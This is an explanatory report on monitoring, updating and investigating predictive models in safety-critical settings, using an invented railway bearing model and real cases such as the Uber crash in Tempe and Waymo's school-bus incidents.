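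The railway might investigate if the model missed 12 or more of the 69. A sound model would miss that many 4% of the time, and a model that misses 20% would do so 75% of the time. The 75% is slightly lower than the formula gives because misses come in whole numbers. During those 14 months, the trackside detector would limit the harm, and the undetected decline would add about 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a derailment.

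A sudden, large drop in performance is easier to notice. If the miss rate jumped to 50%, there would be an 86% chance of the model missing at least three of the next eight failures, and eight failures occur in about seven weeks. A doubling of the false alarm rate would be obvious in the first month.

Checking more often doesn't produce more failures to check. It can also mislead, because 12 separate monthly tests at the 5% level would give at least one false signal in 46% of years. The assurance company DNV (2026) calls monitoring for drift essential but insufficient where failures have severe consequences. One reason is that, as the bearing figures show, a model can get much worse long before the records prove it.

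In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work for errors that users notice every day, but rare and serious errors might harm many patients before monitoring revealed the problem.

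### When acting on an alarm hides the outcome

The calculation above assumes that the railway can confirm all 60 failures a year. If mechanics instead replace every flagged bearing and scrap it unexamined, the 54 failures that the model predicted never happen and are never recorded. The records then contain only the six failures that the model missed and about 1,250 alarms, none followed by a failure. The miss rate calculated from these records is 100%, and every alarm counts as false.

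If the supplier retrains the model on these records, the new version learns that hot, vibrating bearings don't fail. It may then stop flagging them, and failures that the old version prevented will start to happen. The next retraining may restore the lost warning signs, but only after enough of these failures have entered the records. This problem differs from under-reporting because everyone recorded exactly what happened.

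The AUROC, which measures ranking ability, would likewise fall from 0.945 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, because the model had worked and the six remaining failures had scores scattered among those of ordinary bearings.

A harmful model can also appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

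Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the figures for survival after six months are:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 80 survive | 60 survive | 0.62 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 80 survive | 40 survive | 0.71 |

This invented example shows a self-fulfilling prophecy. Twenty more patients die, and their deaths raise the AUROC, which measures how well the model distinguishes patients who survive from those who die. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that its model had improved.

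Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated on past data and still is after people start acting on it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. If 15% of the bearings with a score of 15% still fail after the railway starts withdrawing them, the withdrawals are achieving nothing. Calibration is therefore a fair test of the model during shadow running, but good calibration is a bad sign once staff act on the scores.

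The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, and the paper reports no real deployments. A model's AUROC may fall because the model is preventing harm or because it has become outdated, and AUROC alone doesn't show which. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' health. They criticise American and European regulators for guidance that centres on predictive performance.

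### Recovering the missing outcomes

The railway's easiest remedy is to examine the bearings it removes. The workshop already opens about 1,250 flagged bearings a year, so the extra work is mostly grading and recording the damage. This would recover most of the 54 missing failures. Whether a bearing would have failed within a month is still an engineer's judgement, so the railway should run a few of the removed bearings on a test rig to see how long they last. The engineers should also grade the bearings without seeing the model's scores.

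Random checks provide evidence that is missing when the railway acts only on the model's alarms, but inspecting unflagged bearings at random is hardly worthwhile here. Only about one unflagged score in 20,000 precedes a failure, so 1,000 random inspections a year would find a failing bearing about once in 20 years. It may be more useful to delay action on some of the mildest alarms. If 400 alarms a year were only just above the threshold, the railway could leave a random 40 of these bearings in service, check them by hand every day and withdraw them at the first sign of deterioration. Each result would represent ten alarms. The regulator would have to agree beforehand that the daily checks made this safe. Daily checks would not make it safe to delay action on severe alarms.

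The third remedy is to model the intervention. Engineers record when and why mechanics replaced a bearing, instead of recording it as "did not fail", and estimate how likely it would have been to fail if left in service. They need similar bearings that stayed in service for comparison. If mechanics replace every hot bearing, there are none, and if they replace only the worst-looking ones, the rest aren't comparable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept such methods only with data from large, good randomised trials, or where it is reasonable to assume the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

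They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving randomly chosen caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced can mislead, because other things change too. The railway has only two depots to randomise and too few failures for a quick trial on its trains, so it will probably have to rely on graded parts.

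### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks each input before anyone relies on the score. The simplest kind rejects missing readings and impossible values. A better one also looks for unusual combinations. Suppose temperature and vibration normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ say how many standard deviations each reading lies above or below its average, the monitor can calculate

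d² = (z₁² − 2 × 0.8 × z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.8²).

A bearing two standard deviations above average in both temperature and vibration scores 4.4. One that is equally hot but two standard deviations below average in vibration scores 40, although neither reading is unusual alone. If the readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, 99% of ordinary bearings score below 9.2, so the monitor would pass the first bearing and flag the second.

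That limit would also flag 1% of ordinary bearings, or about 1,200 scores a year. The workshop has room for only about 250 more inspections, so the railway would need a higher limit or a response that takes less workshop time. Failing bearings are also unusual by nature, so if the system discarded the model's score whenever a reading was unfamiliar, the monitor could cancel correct alarms. It would be safer to let the monitor add inspections but never remove them.

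More sophisticated monitors have failed badly in tests. One approach trains a second network to estimate how probable each input is and treats improbable inputs as unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers. The networks rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they were trained on, so a monitor that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

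The model's own confidence isn't a dependable warning either. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating a network's uncertainty and found that the estimates generally became less reliable as the data moved further from the training data. An operator should therefore test a monitor on unfamiliar inputs that its developers never used, and report the monitor's own miss rate and false alarm rate. Naveed and colleagues list new situations, corrupted readings and deliberate attacks as inputs that can lie outside the training data, and a monitor may detect one of these well and another poorly.

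### Conformal prediction and the assumption behind it

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever model produced the scores. Suppose the railway wants to miss no more than 10% of failing bearings. It takes 60 failures that played no part in training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the sixth lowest. The 60 old scores divide the scale into 61 intervals. If the next failing bearing resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of these intervals. Six of them lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is

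6 / 61 = 9.8%.

The guarantee holds without any knowledge of how the model works, which makes the method attractive for opaque models. However, it covers only the average miss rate, 9.8%, over all the sets of 60 failures that the railway might have drawn. For any one set, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 18%. To be 95% confident that its own threshold misses no more than 10% of failures, the railway would have to use the second-lowest score instead of the sixth-lowest.

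The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. In the bearing example, six failures have scores scattered among those of sound bearings. A threshold at the highest of those six scores would typically flag about 15% of sound bearings, or some 18,000 a year, which is more than the workshop could inspect.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the old failures and the next one were equally likely to occur in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If a new grease doubled the share of quiet failures, most of which the model misses, the miss rate would rise from 10% to 18%, but the calculation would still give 10%.

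The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) lowers the threshold after each miss and raises it slightly after each catch, which keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even under drift. But it can adjust only when an outcome is known. With 60 failures a year, and fewer confirmed if replaced parts go unexamined, it would adjust slowly.

### When to fall back and when to withdraw the model

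The railway should decide how it will respond to these signals before it starts using the model, since managers will find reasons to wait once a service depends on it. Its rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A sensor fails or a reading is missing | The system reports a fault, and a mechanic measures the bearing by hand |
| The monitor finds an unfamiliar input | Any alarm stands, and the bearing joins the list for inspection by mileage |
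| Fewer than 70 or more than 140 alarms in a month | Engineers check the sensors and the software within a week |
| The model misses three of a group of eight failures | Inspection by mileage resumes alongside the model while engineers look for the cause |
| Two failures in a year get past both the model and the detector | The railway stops relying on the model, imposes speed limits and tells the regulator |

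The eight-failure rule would give a false signal in about one year in four if the railway applied it to each successive group, so it leads only to extra inspections. If everything worked as designed, two failures would get past both safeguards in only about one year in 27, so that event justifies a much stronger response.

Withdrawing the model makes the railway safer only if mechanics miss fewer failing bearings without it. In the seeded-error test, mechanics without advice missed 25% of failing bearings. Switching off a model whose miss rate has risen to 20% would therefore raise the missed failures from 12 to 15 a year. While the model misses fewer failing bearings than unaided mechanics, the railway should keep the alarms and add inspections. The railway also has to keep enough staff who can inspect bearings without the model, because it can't train them on the day the model fails.

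Sometimes withdrawing a model is clearly right. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because patients during the pandemic were setting off spurious alerts. The hospital could act without seeing inside the model because the alerts showed that something was wrong. Staff would get no such warning from a model that failed by not raising alerts.

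### Approving changes in advance

Retraining is the usual answer to drift, but it creates a new version that the old evidence may not cover. In the United States, a maker normally has to ask the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A 2022 law lets the agency approve planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

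- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific. One of its examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, within a fixed margin of the original. If the new version meets both conditions, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. In another scenario, retraining produces a model that can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs new permission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

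The protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent one would let small losses accumulate. If each update could raise the miss rate by one percentage point, five updates could take it from 10% to 15% without failing any comparison.

If an update fails its test for reasons the maker can't resolve, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure lay outside the plan. This exception needs scrutiny because a bad update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers how they will avoid overfitting to a test set they reuse.

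Adelard's nuclear advice assumes models that stay fixed in service, but the FDA is willing to consider plans under which a device updates itself, preferably within stated limits. So far, most makers of devices with AI features don't use change control plans, which let them get changes approved in advance. This finding comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

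### How much to retest after an update

The railway can borrow the idea even though the FDA's rules don't apply to it. For each kind of change, it asks which claims in the safety case the change could make false, and retests those:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New screen layout | Ordinary software tests, and a trial with mechanics |
| New threshold | Misses and false alarms recalculated from stored scores, with a check on workload |
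| New make of sensor | Old and new sensors side by side on the same bearings |
| Retraining on newer records with the same inputs and label | Regression test on past failures, fresh unseen failures, results for each contractor, and shadow running |
| New label, new kind of input or new type of wagon | Full revalidation, starting with the required performance |

A *regression test* runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases to see what has got worse. Suppose the railway has kept the inputs for 300 failures. The old version catches 270 of them and the new one catches 273. The new version catches 12 failures that the old one missed, but misses nine that the old one caught. Two equally good versions would split those 21 cases at least this unevenly 66% of the time, so the railway has no real evidence of improvement.

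The nine new misses matter more than the total. They may be a normal effect of retraining if they are scattered among bearing types and seasons, but if eight of them come from the smaller contractor's wheelsets, the railway should reject the update, whatever its overall score.

A regression test can't establish the new miss rate, because the supplier probably used many of the same 300 failures to train the new version. The railway needs failures that the supplier didn't use in developing it, and the test of 29 in a row would again take about six months. Meanwhile, the railway can keep the old version in service and run the new one in shadow. If the old version has already become dangerous, the railway may have to switch sooner, with extra inspections until the test is complete. It should also keep the old version ready to restore. Restoring it will fix a problem caused by the update, but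 not one caused by the new grease, which affects both versions.

None of this helps if the supplier changes the model without telling the railway. The railway can detect such a change by running the same 100 stored records through the model every week. An unchanged model should return the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they differ by more than that, the model or the software around it has changed, and the railway should go back to the last version it tested until the supplier explains why.

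## Investigating a model's part in an accident

Suppose a wheel bearing on the invented railway seizes on 9 March and derails a train. On 1 March the bearing model had scored it at 1%, below the 2% alarm threshold, and the trackside detector had let the train pass. An investigator has to find out whether the lack of an alarm contributed to the derailment.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) want robot accidents investigated as rigorously as air and rail accidents. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, they explain that investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. The same three questions suit a model that only gives advice.

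### Preserving the evidence

The investigator's first job is to stop the evidence from changing. The railway and its supplier should immediately save copies of the model version that produced the score, the software that prepared its inputs, the inputs themselves, the settings, and what the mechanic's screen showed.

The investigator should save the inputs the model received, because the sensor database may hold different values a week later. Many databases fill in missing readings that arrive late. The investigator should also record what the screen showed, since the mechanic may have seen a green tick instead of "1%", and compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

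The investigator next builds a timeline of what information was available to whom and when. If a sensor's clock is 20 minutes slow, a reading that came too late for the model to use can appear to have arrived in time. The investigator can align the clocks using an event that several systems recorded, such as the train passing a signal.

### Replaying the case

The investigator then runs the preserved model on the inputs and checks that it gives the original score. Suppose the replay takes its inputs from the sensor database and gives 15% instead of 1%. The investigator reruns all 10,000 scores from 1 March, and 9,940 match. The other 60 are all for bearings measured by one trackside reader. That reader had lost its connection, so the system had used the fleet's average temperature and vibration instead. The real readings arrived the next day and filled the gaps in the database. When the investigator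 repeats the run with the averages in place of those readings, all 10,000 scores match.

A match on the one bearing would have been weak evidence, because many bearings score about 1%. A match on the whole run shows that the investigator has the right version, inputs and settings, but not that the score contributed to the accident.

Replays can fail for other reasons. Some models store information from earlier inputs, so an investigator who starts one afresh gets a different answer. Others use random numbers. A different computer may round differently, which matters when a score is very close to the threshold. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may have kept only the current version. If nobody can explain why a replay failed, the investigator should not use it to draw conclusions about the accident.

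### Changing one thing at a time

With a faithful replay, the investigator can test what would have changed the score. Using the real temperature alone gives a score of 3%, the real vibration alone gives 5%, and both together give 15%. Any of these would have triggered an alarm on 1 March, so the lost connection explains why there was none.

The investigator still has to determine whether an alarm would have prevented the derailment. If the workshop withdraws 70% of flagged wheelsets within eight days, an alarm would have had about a 70% chance of preventing it. Replaying the model cannot provide this figure, because it depends on the workshop.

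Winfield and colleagues recommend *why-because analysis*, in which investigators draw a graph of the events and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. In their invented example, a home robot fails to call for help when an elderly woman falls. The robot was too far away to hear her, disinfectant had damaged its sensors, and it had lost its wireless link to the home's other equipment. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet.

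Wearing the bracelet would not have helped, because it relied on the same broken link. Better hearing would not have helped either, because the robot could not have passed on the alarm. An investigator who tested only one change at a time might dismiss both, although they would matter if the link were working. Investigators therefore also need to test plausible combinations of changes.

Comparing the case with the training data shows whether the model could have learned from similar cases. If engineers had deleted every record with a missing reading, the model was never trained on a case like this one. To test whether the deletion affected the bearing's score, they should retrain the model perhaps 20 times with those records and 20 times without, because a different random start can also change the score.

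An explanation method can't replace these tests. Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, would correctly show that ordinary temperature and vibration readings kept this score low. But they wouldn't show that the system had made up both readings, that the workshop might have been too slow, or why the trackside detector failed. They explain only the score, and the cause of an accident also depends on what people and other equipment did.

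The last step is to examine the decisions behind the model. The investigator would ask who chose to fill gaps with averages, whether anyone had tested what happens when the connection is lost, and whether staff knew that the reader was down. The answers may lead to more useful recommendations than studying the model itself.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators built from Uber's recorded data and a playback of its sensor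 readings:

| Seconds before impact | Software classified the woman as | Software predicted that she would |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Stay out of the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travel along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
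| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software did not use the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds as she walked across the road, but the software never identified her as crossing it.

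Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the victim as one. The timeline doesn't show why. One passage in the report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while another says the software could identify pedestrians but didn't account for them crossing there. The investigators could explain the wrong predictions from the software's rules, but they didn't fully explain the wrong classifications.

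The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the wait began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

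A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that removing the one-second wait, without changing the limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. If it had braked immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The hardest braking the road allowed would have stopped the car in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect instantly.

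The investigators checked Uber's data against other sources. Volvo's equipment had separately recorded the seconds around the impact, and its data on the car's movement agreed with Uber's. Volvo's data couldn't confirm the classifications, which only Uber's system had recorded. The operator said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The dashcam video made the road look darker than it was, so investigators went back at the same time of night and found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough for an operator to see her.

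The NTSB considered three changes that might have prevented the death:

- An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.
- Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off when its own system was driving, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations by Volvo and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- Uber's software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Uber's simulation.

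Volvo and Uber both had an interest in the results. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Uber's result had less support. Its engineers had changed the software after the crash, so the simulation did not test the new software on an unseen case and could not show how it would handle another unusual pedestrian.

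The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, and had no dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but didn't adequately compensate for its software's inability to account for them. Further factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

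Naming the operator first could encourage a company to blame the person nearest the accident. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they didn't fully control. In Tempe the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had relied on one person to stay alert while a machine drove. The NTSB also criticised that reliance, since people are very poor at watching automation for failures, a problem that replacing the operator would not have solved.

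### Waymo's taxis and school buses

The NTSB is still investigating Waymo, whose driverless taxis have repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no collision.

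Unlike in Tempe, where a human failed to correct the software, here the software had already stopped the car and a human gave it the wrong answer. An investigator would want to know what picture the assistant saw, how clear and recent it was, and how long the assistant had to answer. The preliminary account gives only the software's question and the assistant's reply. Replaying the software alone wouldn't fill in these missing details, which also matter when a model advises a mechanic or a doctor.

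The NTSB opened the investigation in January 2026 and later added an incident from 25 March, Talk1370 reports. The agency expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In early September, the agency's account was still preliminary and gave no probable cause.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, is examining whether Waymo's software fix worked. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after that date, so on 6 November 2026 it opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) reports that the public can't see the total number of incidents, and that Waymo says it has had no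 citations since March.

The incidents after the fix show that it didn't eliminate the problem, but knowing that most incidents came after it isn't enough to tell whether it helped. If there were 10 incidents in the 60 school days before the fix and 20 in the 120 school days after it, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the daily rate would be the same. If the number of taxis had also doubled, the rate per taxi would have halved. NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped buses in each period. Waymo needs the same kind of figure to support its claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

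A second Waymo case shows how the choice of comparison can affect a counterfactual. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, while an attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including their speed.

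### What a recorder should keep

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka propose that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

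The draft requires each record to include the robot's own time in case its clock disagrees with the recorder's, which would help an investigator build a timeline. But it makes the robot's version number, its sensor readings, and its decisions and their reasons optional, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave an investigator unable to replay anything. Each record also carries a non-cryptographic checksum, a code for detecting corrupted data, but someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

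An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. The Volvo modules in the Tempe car held only 8 to 15 seconds. Any of these would be too short for the bearing model, which predicts a month ahead. But at two kilobytes per score, a year's 120,000 scores would take up only about 240 megabytes, so the railway has no need to overwrite them.

For each score, the railway should keep everything needed to trace the recommendation, including the inputs, the model version and the mechanic's decision. So that investigators can run a replay and build a timeline, it should also record when each reading arrived, the version of the software around the model, any random numbers used, what the screen showed, when the mechanic decided and what happened to the bearing.

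The railway should also keep each model version, its training data and a machine that can run it. It should test this setup once a year by replaying an old month of data, so that it finds any gaps before an accident.

Even a complete recording may not explain a model's decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This is plausible when the reasoning consists of written rules, like the rules for predicting paths in Tempe. In a large neural network, the recorded states are only numbers, so the investigator would still have to test which inputs affected the decision.

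Investigators also need witnesses' accounts. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteers played the injured person, witnesses and investigators. The investigators considered the recorder's data alongside interviews. Witnesses can misremember, as the Tempe operator's account suggests, but they may be the only people who can say whether staff knew the trackside reader was down.

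### Logging and reporting under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months could be too short for the railway. If an investigator finds in March that the model started to go wrong the previous summer, the earliest logs may already be gone. The railway should keep logs for several years and suspend all deletion after an accident.

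*Article 73* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They have up to 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A supplier can send an incomplete report first, which helps because a careful replay may take longer than the deadline allows. The supplier must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Retraining a model soon after an accident without telling them could break this rule.

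A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Industry has criticised the definition's terms as vague (DLA Piper, 2025). Draft guidance gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

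Near misses can fall outside the definition. If the trackside detector stopped a train because of a faulty bearing that the model had missed, nobody would be hurt, and the supplier might not have to report it. The railway should investigate such cases anyway, because it can learn from them without waiting for a derailment.

The European Commission originally expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The July amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so suppliers should check which date applies to them. Rail equipment may instead come under separate industry rules.

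### Secrecy, privacy and blame

Uber's driving system was proprietary, but the NTSB obtained its data and published enough to explain the crash. The investigators still depended on Uber to run the playback. An investigator should watch any replay the supplier runs, choose additional cases without warning, and compare the replayed scores for those cases with the original logs. This would make it harder for the supplier to substitute a newer model. The investigator can keep the weights confidential while publishing the inputs, scores and tests that support the conclusions.

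Good records can also intrude on people's privacy. The Tempe investigators used video of the operator's face and data on what she watched on her phone, and a home robot's recorder could hold video of somebody's private life. The railway could delete routine video after a few days but keep scores and readings for years. It could also encrypt the records, limit access to incident investigators and log each time someone opens them.

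Mechanics will be less candid if managers use these records to discipline them. A mechanic who expects punishment for overruling the model may accept every recommendation. Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, investigators may use information collected in major accident inquiries only to improve safety. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

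The separation is not complete. Police also investigated the Tempe crash, and the NTSB used streaming records that the police had obtained. Reports under Article 73 go to market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, so suppliers may be cautious about what they admit. Pilots were similarly reluctant to report incidents to the FAA until NASA took over collecting the reports. The railway could have a safety team independent of managers investigate near misses, and could promise staff that it won't use their honest accounts to discipline them. It should tell them in advance that this promise can't stop the police or a court from demanding the records.
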